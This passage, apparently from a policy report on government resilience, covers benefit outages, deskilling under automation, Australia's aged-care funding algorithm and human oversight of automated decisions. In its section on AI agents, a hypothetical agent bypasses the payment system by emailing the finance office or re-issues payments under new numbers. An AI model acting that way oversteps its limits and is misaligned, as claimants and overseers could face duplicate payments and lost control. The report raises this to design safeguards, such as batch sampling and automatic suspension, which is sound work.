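| Twice as many trained staff | 40,000 | 8 |
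| The outage lasts ten days | 140,000 | 28 |
| Spare capacity is only 1,000 a day | 70,000 | 70 |

Spare capacity matters a great deal, but cost-cutting would remove it. An agency that has cut its capacity to match ordinary demand can take more than two months to recover from one bad week.

The 500 staff are useful mainly because the agency can choose whose claims they decide, since they shorten the recovery by only six days. They can handle 30 per cent of each day's claims, so if no more than 30 per cent of applicants are in urgent need, all of those can get a decision promptly. To find them, whoever answers the telephone has to ask early on whether the caller has money for food and rent. If 40 per cent are in urgent need, 2,000 people a day will not get a prompt decision, and the agency would do better to pay everyone in that group a flat emergency sum after a few basic checks and decide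 their claims later.

### Records that work without the network

A caseworker deciding a claim by hand needs the rules, a form and a way to confirm who the applicant is. For an existing claimant, she also needs to know what the agency last paid, when the next payment is due and where to send it. The agency can copy these payment details to encrypted drives every night, then disconnect the drives from the network. A portable file of everyone's bank details is worth stealing, so it should hold as little as possible and very few people should be able to open it. The agency should also keep staff telephone numbers offline, because email may be down too.

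A staffed office isn't much of a fallback if the staff still need the computer. The day after the attack, the PCS union called for every jobcentre in Britain to close, because staff without access to some systems couldn't carry out necessary security checks, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Visiting in person is the obvious alternative for people who can't log in, but a plan that relies on it needs a way for staff to do those checks offline.

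The Daejeon fire forced South Korea's health authorities to collect reports of infectious disease by hand. Korean law already sets an order of priority for these reports. Doctors must report the most dangerous diseases, such as Ebola, immediately, many others within 24 hours, and some, including influenza, within a week. A health office can handle a single Ebola report by telephone about as well as by computer, and weekly influenza figures can wait a little.

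Paper is much worse than software at showing patterns. If ten clinics in different districts each see one case of the same food poisoning, software can group them that evening, but on paper someone has to collect the ten forms and notice the resemblance. Late reports can also distort the figures. If staff enter a week's forms on the following Monday and the software dates each case by its entry, the chart will show no cases for a week and then a sudden spike. The form needs a space for the date the patient fell ill, and the person typing it in has to use that date.

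### Finding enough staff

Reports differ on how many staff the DWP moved to its telephone lines on Monday 30 November. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* and the BBC report both give 600, while Centrum.cz gives 1,400. HeadTopics' *DWP urges public to hold off calls after AI-enabled cyber attack*, a brief summary of a Daily Mail story, gives "over 1,000".

Most likely, 600 was an early figure and the department kept adding people. The larger number may also include staff whom the smaller one left out, but none of these accounts explains the gap. The difference matters for judging the response because, if each person took 40 calls a day, 600 could answer 24,000 and 1,400 could answer 56,000. Universal Credit alone has 8.4 million claimants, so the department had good reason to ask people to ring only if their problem was urgent.

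These employees normally did other work, which Centrum.cz points out would still need doing when they returned. The fictional agency has the same problem, because its calculation assumes the 500 caseworkers have no other work. If they usually investigate complex cases, a second backlog will build up during the outage.

Staff also have to know the job, as Canada found when it introduced Phoenix, a payroll system for federal employees, in early 2016. Phoenix was commercial software that applied more than 80,000 fixed rules. The government had already eliminated about 1,200 pay advisers' jobs in its departments and moved the work to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The centre had about 550 employees, and few of the experienced advisers moved there.

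Phoenix then underpaid some people, overpaid others and failed to pay some at all. By mid-2017, more than 150,000 employees were waiting for pay problems to be corrected. Canada's auditor general (2018), in *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System*, called the project an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". Managers had also removed functions from the software and cancelled a pilot, so the staff cuts were only part of the cause. But the cuts made every other error harder to repair, because correcting a payroll mistake takes someone who can work out by hand what the person should have received. The government, which had counted the savings from the new system before finding out whether it worked, ended up opening temporary pay offices and hiring advisers back.

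### How unused skills fade

Canada lost its expertise by cutting jobs, but an agency can also lose it even if no one leaves. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought automation makes people worse at both tasks.

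The operator of an automated system has to monitor it and take over when something goes wrong. Monitoring is difficult because even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking over depends on skills that fade without practice. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn which methods work by trying them and seeing the results. An operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be a beginner again when she has to take over. She also needs more skill than on a normal day, because something unusual has happened.

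The first generation of operators can hide this problem because they ran the plant by hand before the machines arrived, which their successors never did. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. But after years of trouble-free running, a manager will naturally see the training budget as something to cut.

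A benefits office is more forgiving than a chemical plant because a caseworker can stop to look up a rule without risking an explosion. She can work from a printed guide or use a spreadsheet on a disconnected laptop. But she'll be slower, and the agency's estimates depend on her speed. If half of the 500 caseworkers have never calculated an award and manage only 4 claims a day, the group decides 4,000 a day instead of 6,000. The backlog after five days then rises to 80,000, even if the beginners' decisions are all correct.

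Some recent evidence of how quickly skills might fade comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software uses machine learning to highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the AI. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

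Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The paper suggests that they had come to rely on the software and paid less attention without it.

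This was an observational comparison of two periods, and other things changed between them. The study included 795 examinations from before the introduction of AI and 1,382 from afterwards, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The later patients may also have had fewer growths to find. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of the AI-assisted examinations, which is also below the earlier unassisted rate, so if the software helps at all, something other than lost skill was probably lowering the figures. The study makes it plausible that doctors lost skill within months, but it doesn't establish how much of the drop came from that, and spotting a growth on a video is a different task from applying benefit law.

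Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control on every shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impossible. The fictional agency could ask each of its 500 caseworkers to decide one real claim a week from the original documents, without seeing the computer's result. At 12 claims a day, this would take a sixtieth of the working week. Besides preparing staff for an outage, it would help to expose silent failures by producing 500 independent decisions a week to compare with the software's. If programmers had entered an earnings limit wrongly and the error affected 1 claim in 100, the caseworkers would come across about five examples in the first week.

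### Protecting people who miss a deadline

An outage can put claimants in breach of rules they cannot follow. In *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, the Department for Work and Pensions promised not to sanction people, meaning cut their benefit, if the attack stopped them attending appointments or updating their details. The department did not suspend sanctions generally, and penalties it had already processed still applied.

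Jacob Dwight, a 21-year-old from Stockport, told the BBC that he had missed a meeting and couldn't get into his account to explain why. He feared losing a quarter of his income. If he missed the meeting for a reason unrelated to the login problem, such as illness, the promise arguably covers his late explanation but not his absence. An official will have to separate the two while the department has a backlog of other work.

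A broader rule would be easier to run. The department could extend everybody's deadline if it fell during the outage or in the week afterwards. Some people who would have missed the deadline anyway would benefit, but staff wouldn't have to examine thousands of excuses, and nobody would lose their rent money because they explained themselves badly.

The DWP also said that people who couldn't claim online could have their claims backdated "where appropriate" once services returned, and that people with urgent cases could telephone. Backdating replaces the money a claimant would have received, but it arrives too late for bills due during the outage. Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack* also warned that claimants can't backdate three disability benefits, including Personal Independence Payment, although they could still claim them by telephone.

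So the department's general advice to wait unless the matter was urgent could cost a disabled person money. Suppose a woman would qualify for £100 a week. She doesn't think her claim is an emergency, so she keeps the line free for others, as the department asked. She applies ten days late, when the website returns, and loses about £140. The department could prevent this by recording a caller's name and the date in a one-minute call and treating that as the start of the claim, or by changing the rule for the length of the outage.

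Citizens Advice told people to try to claim every day and to write down when they had tried, whom they had spoken to and how long they had waited. That is sound advice for anyone who might later have to prove their case, but the department is much better placed to provide the evidence because it knows exactly when its website was down. It could accept any date a claimant gives within that period unless it has reason to doubt them.

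### Starting again

Reopening everything at once after an attack is risky because an intruder might still have access. The DWP restored its internal systems first and reopened the Universal Credit website on Wednesday 2 December. Existing claimants could update their accounts again, but new ones still had to prove their identity by telephone or at a jobcentre. Online accounts for the state pension and child maintenance, and applications for Pension Credit, came back about a week after the attack, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*. The department warned that access might be intermittent at first. It had made no estimate of the cost by 3 December, according to a minister's reply in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

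When a system comes back, its records stop at the moment it went down. Staff must add everything that people did in the meantime and settle any conflicts, which is called reconciliation. The fictional agency has 30,000 paper decisions to enter. If entering one uses as much of the spare capacity as deciding a new claim, the agency has 100,000 items to process and needs 20 days, the same as if nobody had done any manual work, although the urgent claimants still got their money early. If entering a decision takes a quarter of the effort, the total is equivalent to 77,500 claims and takes 15½ days. A paper form whose boxes match the fields on the screen makes entry faster, so it is worth designing one in advance.

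Staff should also enter the payments they made by hand before the software starts paying people again. Suppose a man applied online an hour before the failure, heard nothing and applied again by telephone two days later. A caseworker approved the second application and paid him. If the agency restarts the software before anyone enters that payment, the software will find his first application in the queue and pay him again. After entering the manual payments, staff should have the software calculate the payments for waiting applications without sending any money. They can compare a sample with the paper records and release a small batch before the rest. If the agency overpaid someone through its own haste, it should correct the amount gently and not treat the duplicate as a sign of fraud.

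The agency also has to choose whose claims to decide first. If it starts with the oldest, nobody in the example waits more than about three and a half days, but everyone who applies in the two weeks after the restart faces some delay. If it decides each day's new claims on time and uses only spare capacity for the old ones, new applicants face no delay, but some of the 70,000 wait as long as 14 days. The total waiting time is the same under both policies. Deciding new claims first may tempt managers because the agency's daily performance figures immediately look normal again, even though the whole delay falls on people who have already waited.

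### When an AI agent picks up where it left off

An AI agent can make duplicate payments more likely, because it may resume unfinished work before anyone has told it what people did by hand. Suppose an agent is sending 300 emergency payments. It sends the 180th instruction and the bank pays, but the network fails before the bank's confirmation arrives. The agent's record shows 179 completed payments and one attempt with no reply. That record doesn't show whether the instruction was lost on the way out or the confirmation on the way back. The claimant may be paid twice if the agent tries again, or not at all if it doesn't. For the same reason, an agent that orders wheelchairs for a hospital could place an order for 40 twice.

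Ordinary software has the same problem. The standard remedy is to make the operation idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect, just as pressing a lift button twice still brings one lift. For example, each payment carries a unique number, and when a second instruction arrives with the same number, the bank returns the original result without paying again.

An agent built on a language model can defeat this protection. When its first attempt fails, it may start a new request with a new number, or bypass the payment system and email the finance office. The bank or the supplier then sees two different orders. The agency can prevent the new number by having fixed-rule software create it from the claim and the payment period, so that every attempt to pay the same person for the same week carries the same number. To prevent the agent from bypassing the payment system, the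 agency has to limit it to a single route for sending money.

The protection can also expire, because some payment services delete old numbers after a day or so. After a five-day outage, the bank might treat a repeated instruction as new. The agency should therefore keep its agents switched off when the rest of the system restarts. Staff can ask the bank for a list of the payments it made, add the ones that caseworkers made by hand, and give the agents only the payments still due.

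## Can officials with the power to override a system use it?

Caseworkers who keep practising manual decisions can also recognise when a program has got one wrong, but they may not be able to act on it. Suppose a program gives an elderly woman too little home care. A case override would raise her level of care before the decision letter goes out, and a system stop would protect other people from the same fault. If nobody uses either, she can appeal, but she has to manage with too little care while she waits for a decision.

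| What it takes | Case override | System stop | Later appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A rule that lets the official replace the result | A standing power to suspend the program, and a lawful way to decide cases without it | A reviewer's power to decide the case afresh |
| Reasons | Why the program gave this result, and the original evidence | Error rates across many cases | An explanation the claimant can understand and dispute |
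| Time | Enough minutes per case to disagree | Permission to act within hours | A deadline that a sick person can meet |
| Skill | Knowledge of the law or the clinical work | The ability to tell a pattern from chance | Usually an adviser or advocate |
| No penalty | No mark against staff who disagree | No blame for the outage that follows | No loss of existing support for asking |

The power to override a system can be useless if officials lack any one of these. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reported that officials who applied Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework had the legal authority, but the software had no step for using it. The software for Australia's aged-care tool includes an override function, but the law forbids staff to use it for most decisions about care at home.

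### How an interview becomes a funding level

The Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for help such as cleaning, gardening and preparing meals so that older Australians can stay out of residential care. An assessor interviews the applicant, for up to three hours in complex cases, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). About 24 per cent of these interviews take place by telephone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level and another determines how urgent the case is. An official called an assessment delegate then approves the outcome.

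*Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law, describes the funding algorithm's three layers. The algorithm starts with what the person can and can't do. It then accounts for how well the person is already managing. If two women both need help to shower and one has a daughter who provides it, the other may get more funding. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's care more complicated than that of others in a similar position.

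The legislation sets out the first two layers as fixed rules, but it doesn't list the regression equations (formulas with weights estimated from data) used to adjust for compounding factors. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the whole thing a rules-based algorithm.

There are eight funding levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A mistake of one level costs the person, or the government, between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. Assessors can also type notes in their own words, but the algorithm doesn't use them. If an assessor writes that the husband who does all the lifting is about to have an operation, the note can affect the support plan but not the funding.

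### How assessors lost the override

Assessors had reason to expect that they could correct the tool's result. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that they could override the tool during its early trials, and that departmental guidance said they would have the same power later. Officials told a Senate hearing that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove that power. The change took effect when the programme began, and the department scheduled the revised manual for release only the day before.

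Staff can still depart from the result to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care. But they can't move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support, and the department made no exception for First Nations people. The department argues that the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribe the criteria for each level, so officials have no authority to choose a different level.

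The software prompts anyone who uses the override to give a reason. The department told assessors' employers that it would monitor overrides as part of managing their contracts, although it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. Those contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, so managers have an incentive to discourage staff from using the override.

At the hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they couldn't change the result. Julia Atkinson, a department official, called them a "check and balance" and said they confirm that the tool has accurate information about the person. This is a useful check on data entry, but it doesn't protect people when the answers are right and the formula is wrong.

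The government defends the tool mainly for its consistency. Greg Pugh, another official, told senators that under the old system people with similar needs got vastly different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25 per cent of home-care packages were at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60 per cent. Needs seem unlikely to vary that much between regions. Pugh also cited A$4 billion in unspent packages as a sign that some people had received more than they needed, though it might also mean that people couldn't find a carer to hire.

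The trials give weaker support for removing people's discretion. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review 22,002 assessments it had collected in a live trial in 2023. The consultants thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. They did not examine whether it would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

### Complaints, reviews and a promised way round the algorithm

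By March 2026, 989 people had asked for a review, compared with 178 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system, according to SBS News. Liao puts the 2024–25 figure at 170. The department had finished 606 of the new reviews by early June. It changed 132 decisions and confirmed 92. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The outcomes of the other 65 are unexplained.

In the 224 cases where the department is known to have confirmed or changed the decision, it changed 59 per cent. People with strong grounds are more likely to complain, so this figure doesn't measure the tool's overall error rate. The reviewers presumably have to follow the same Rules as the assessors, so they may mostly have corrected wrong answers. An applicant has only 28 days to ask for a review and, according to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental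 problem remains* (2026), may wait 90 days for the result.

The government responded in early June by announcing a faster route for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly failed to account for how quickly they were deteriorating. From 29 June it also let assessors correct a mistaken entry in a finished assessment. If the correction changed the funding level, the assessor's manager would choose between the original level and the new one, but nobody could choose any other level.

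Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reported that by 2 July the Senate had passed an opposition bill to restore the override, over Labor's objections. The lower house, where Labor has a majority, would also have to pass it. The aged-care minister, Sam Rae, promised his own mechanism for people "whose circumstances don’t fit neatly into a tool" (quoted in Aged Care Insite). Assessors would refer these cases to the System Governor, the new law's title for the head of the department, who could change the outcome in exceptional circumstances. The government gave further details on 16 October, but the mechanism is not due to open until January 2027. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC story, describes it as already established, which seems to confuse the announcement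 with the opening.

Only head office can use this case override. It might suit rare and complicated cases, but a rapidly deteriorating patient would have to wait for a decision from Canberra. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) had already listed flaws in the tool, along with long waits and high charges, among the features of the programme that were "all too often accelerating decline".

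The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published an investigation on 26 October 2026 that found the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reported his view that the department had not understood important parts of its own legal rules and perhaps still did not. The department had cited its 2023 trial and its consultations as evidence for the tool, but Anderson replied that these concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

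He also called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both could be right, since staff could read the equations but the public could not. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson was not yet sure that outsiders could use this information to reproduce a result.

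UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that the department had not checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, and had not made their employers meet the quality-control terms in their contracts. An override is less useful if the person using it is unqualified. Anderson still recommended changing the law so that delegates could replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or against the interests of the person being assessed. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its escalation route.

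Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* reported that one family told the Ombudsman their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The investigation didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027. A Senate committee has called for an immediate change in the law, in an interim report, to allow an override at the point of assessment. Labor senators reserved their position until the final report, due in November 2027.

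### Do people notice when the advice is wrong?

An override helps only if staff use it on the right cases. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a performance prediction that other evidence contradicted. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In all three experiments, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

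This result eases the concern that officials defer especially to machines, but it is less reassuring about whether they catch errors. An official who gives in equally to a wrong computer and a wrong colleague shows no automation bias by this measure but still lets the error through.

In the experiment with 904 people, participants were also more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made them more alert to discrimination. If that is the reason, the difference could shrink as memories of the scandal fade.

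Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested more directly whether human oversight prevents discrimination in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Those advised by a system that discriminated were as likely to follow the advice as those advised by a system designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so a lack of vigilance was only part of the problem.

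Officials may also override a system because its advice contradicts their first impressions. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) describes an experiment in which 124 Dutch police officers received recommendations from a mock predictive-policing system. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and adding an explanation did not affect their trust. Officials who respond this way will reject some bad advice, but also good advice that contradicts their intuition.

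Some of the best evidence for a human check comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on a child-protection hotline there use a machine-learning risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and the fault caused the software to display wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the callers, so they knew things the score didn't take into account. An aged-care assessor who has spent three hours in someone's home is also likely to know things a score leaves out.

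Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 of a standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Working together tended to improve the results when people were better than the AI at the task, but human involvement tended to reduce the AI's accuracy when the AI was better. A government therefore needs to know which is better at the job before it decides who should have the last word, and nobody has published that comparison for aged care.

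### When oversight makes a bad system respectable

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and government, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when officials obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He starts from experiments in which people failed to spot bad advice, and reasons that a policy doesn't protect anyone if people can't do what it requires. But a minister can still cite the policy to reassure the public, so an agency may adopt a system that would have looked unacceptable without human oversight. When something goes wrong, the agency can then blame the person overseeing the system.

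The aged-care case closely fits parts of this argument. The delegate is officially the decision-maker but must approve a result determined by somebody else's formula. The independent MP Monique Ryan accused the department of blaming assessors for the tool's inappropriate results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The Australian Human Rights Commission says in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) that responsibility stays with the institutions that design and run such systems.

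Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its plan for human oversight works, before the public and their representatives approve the algorithm. Good evidence often comes only from use, but an agency can avoid this problem by running the program for some months without acting on its results, much as Taylor Fry suggested. A harder objection is that rejecting an algorithm leaves in place the old way of deciding, which in Australia gave people very different packages in different regions. Green's test would be fairer if the agency also had to show how often its staff make mistakes without the program.

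### When officials make good results worse

Human discretion can do serious damage. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in the United States. An algorithm predicts whether a defendant is likely to commit misconduct if released before trial, and the judge may override its recommendation. It is difficult to compare the judges' decisions with the algorithm's recommendations because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free, so the researchers used differences between judges who handled similar cases.

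In one study, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events. Removing the override for every judge would have improved average performance, but it would also have blocked the good overrides made by these few.

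Hiring managers have a similar record. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Employees hired after the test came in stayed about 15 per cent longer, but the more often managers overruled it, the sooner their hires left.

Another study of bail reached a different conclusion. Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* reports that seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. These results may not apply to other courts, and are even less likely to apply to a benefits office.

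Even careful staff can make matters worse if the program is already fairly accurate. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong. Staff correct 300 of those (60 per cent), but they also wrongly change 380 of the 9,500 correct decisions (only 4 per cent). That leaves 580 wrong decisions (500 − 300 + 380), 80 more than if staff had done nothing.

The staff in this example are good at their job by most standards. They do damage because there are 19 good decisions for every bad one, so even a small rate of mistaken changes adds up. The same staff would have a different effect on a program with a different error rate:

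| Wrong at the start | Wrong decisions corrected | Good decisions spoiled | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 392 | 472 |
| 500 | 300 | 380 | 580 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 360 | 760 |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 320 | 1,120 |

Suppose staff correct a share h of the program's wrong decisions and spoil a share f of its good ones. Overrides then do more good than harm if the program is wrong more often than f ÷ (h + f), which here is 0.04 ÷ 0.64, or 6.25 per cent. Nobody has published an error rate for the aged-care tool, so it isn't possible to say whether it is above or below that threshold.

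Counting errors also treats them as equally serious. If the 300 corrections restore care to people who might otherwise fall in the shower, and most of the 380 mistakes give people slightly more gardening help than they need, the override may be well worth having. The government would still have to pay for those mistakes, and in a programme with a fixed budget they would lengthen the wait for others.

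### Making an override more accurate

Staff should make their own judgement before they see the computer's result. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal, Arrese and Matute, 2024), people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement. An aged-care assessor could choose a provisional level at the end of the interview, run the tool, and reconsider only if the two differ. This would take a minute or so and would let the department continuously compare its staff's judgements with its formula's results.

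Requiring officials to give a reason for each override discourages arbitrary ones and creates a useful record. If the reasons for 40 of 60 overrides in a month involve the same disease, the formula probably handles that disease badly and needs repair. At the Senate hearing, the department could not say how often delegates had challenged the tool's result, so it lacked this kind of warning.

But requiring officials to give reasons can discourage them from overriding a system if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of writing. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. An office can reduce the imbalance by offering a short list of reasons to choose from and asking staff to also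 justify a random sample of the results they accept.

A second official could check overrides before they take effect. The worked example has 680 overrides, of which 300 are right and 380 are wrong. Suppose the second official approves 90 per cent of the right ones and rejects 70 per cent of the wrong ones. That leaves 270 good corrections and 114 mistakes, so the number of wrong decisions falls to 500 − 270 + 114 = 344. The office checks fewer than 7 per cent of its cases twice, but the result depends on the second official thinking independently.

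Checking only the overrides would miss the errors that nobody noticed. Of the 9,320 results that staff accepted, 200 (about 2 per cent) are wrong, so a random sample of 300 accepted results would contain about six errors. The office can judge its staff on accuracy in such samples, which is fairer than counting how often they disagree with the computer. It could also learn who overrides well and, as the bail study suggests, give those people more difficult cases.

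A manager can also use sampling to decide when to stop the whole system. Suppose the office checks 200 of the program's original results each week and normally finds about 10 wrong. It decides in advance to suspend the program if it finds 20 or more in a week. If the true error rate stays at 5 per cent, chance alone would trigger a stop about once in seven years. If the rate doubles to 10 per cent, each week's sample has a slightly better than even chance of triggering a stop, so the fault would probably last only two or three weeks.

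A threshold of this kind protects the official who gives the order, because she is following a rule that her superiors approved when nobody was under pressure. But stopping the system requires a legal way to decide cases by hand in the meantime, and staff who can still do the work. In Australian home care, the law allows only the algorithm's result, so if the system were stopped, officials could not set anyone's funding level until somebody changed the Rules.

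### Why case review can't keep pace with a fast agent

All of these checks depend on people having time to look at results before the results do much harm. Suppose an AI agent works around the clock and finishes one benefit case every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. If an official needs five minutes to review a case properly, she can review 96 in an eight-hour day, so the agency needs 90 officials to keep up with one agent. With fewer, the agency will either build up a queue or, more likely, let officials approve cases without reading them.

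Weekly sampling comes too late as well. The agent would complete 60,480 cases before anyone added up the week's errors. Some of its actions, such as closing a claim, can be reversed and apologised for, but sending a claimant's medical file to the wrong address can't be undone.

The agency therefore has to set limits that apply before a person intervenes. One option is to hold the agent's work in batches of 500 and release each batch only after officials have checked 50 of its cases at random. If 10 per cent of a batch is wrong, the chance that the sample contains no errors is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200. If only 1 per cent is wrong, the sample contains no errors about 60 per cent of the time, so this check is better at catching sudden breakdowns than rare errors.

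Checking every batch would take 9 officials instead of 90. An agency with only one official can limit the agent to about 960 cases a day. Fixed-rule software can examine every case in a fraction of a second and block anything obviously out of bounds, such as a payment above the legal maximum. The software can also suspend the agent automatically if it blocks too many cases in an hour, even when the official with the power to stop the agent is asleep.

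## How can a government stress-test an institution?

An agency that has printed paper forms, named a deputy and set a threshold for stopping its software still doesn't know whether these measures work. It can stage a failure to find out before a real emergency. Governments took the term "stress test" and part of the method from banking.

### From bank capital to unpaid claimants

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, American supervisors began to examine whether the country's 19 largest bank holding companies could survive a deeper recession and keep lending. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, Bernanke (2009), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, called the simultaneous review unprecedented.

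Every bank had to estimate its losses under the same two scenarios. One followed the average forecast, with unemployment at 8.8 per cent in 2010. In the harsher one, unemployment reached 10.3 per cent and house prices fell by 22 per cent in 2009 and another 7 per cent in 2010. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), a useful test should be "severe but plausible", and the harsher scenario was not meant to be the worst case. Supervisors used forecasters' past errors to estimate the chance of unemployment that high at about 10 per cent.

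Banks already ran their own stress tests, but the common scenarios and the outside check were new. More than 150 supervisors and analysts reviewed the banks' estimates and compared them with benchmarks they had calculated independently. A bank that fell short had to raise capital, even though it was not insolvent. The US Treasury had promised to supply capital to eligible banks.

The scenarios soon became outdated. By late April, the consensus forecast for 2010 unemployment had risen from 8.8 to 9.3 per cent, a third of the way to the figure in the harsher scenario. A ministry that reuses the same scenarios every year will also find that they become outdated.

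The American test was a financial calculation, so it couldn't show whether a bank's computers would restart after a fire. British regulators took up that problem in a 2018 discussion paper. It led to the rules in *Operational resilience* (2021), published by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Since March 2022, firms have had to list the important services they provide to outsiders and set an impact tolerance for each.

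Under the British rules, firms must assume that a disruption has already happened, regardless of its cause or probability. This stops a committee from avoiding the exercise by arguing that, for example, a fire in any particular building is unlikely in any particular year. Each tolerance for disruption must include a length of time, and a firm can add a volume, such as the maximum number of delayed payments. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022) also covers services that keep running on unreliable data. Such a service is outside its tolerance, and suspending it may do less harm than keeping it running.

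A government has to adapt the standard so that a benefits ministry's tolerance for disruption depends on what happens to claimants. A bank sets its tolerance at the point where more disruption would endanger the bank itself or, for some firms, the financial system. A benefits ministry can't go bankrupt, so by that measure it could leave people unpaid for months and still be within tolerance.

The authority also expects firms to test scenarios in which they will probably exceed their tolerances. A reverse stress test starts from a collapse and works back to its causes. British financial regulators have required them since the aftermath of the 2008 crisis. A benefits agency might start with a Friday evening on which 100,000 people haven't received the money due that morning. This could only happen if the agency had no list of whom to pay, the list was wrong, nobody could authorise the payments,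 or the bank never received them.

Staff then look for events that could cause one of these failures and also block the remedy. They might discover that officials need the same government sign-in service to authorise payments and open the backup list, so one expired security certificate could stop both. A rehearsal of a data-centre fire might never have tested the sign-in service. The method still relies on staff imagining the causes, and a tired group tends to stop at the first convincing one.

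### Six ways to stage a failure

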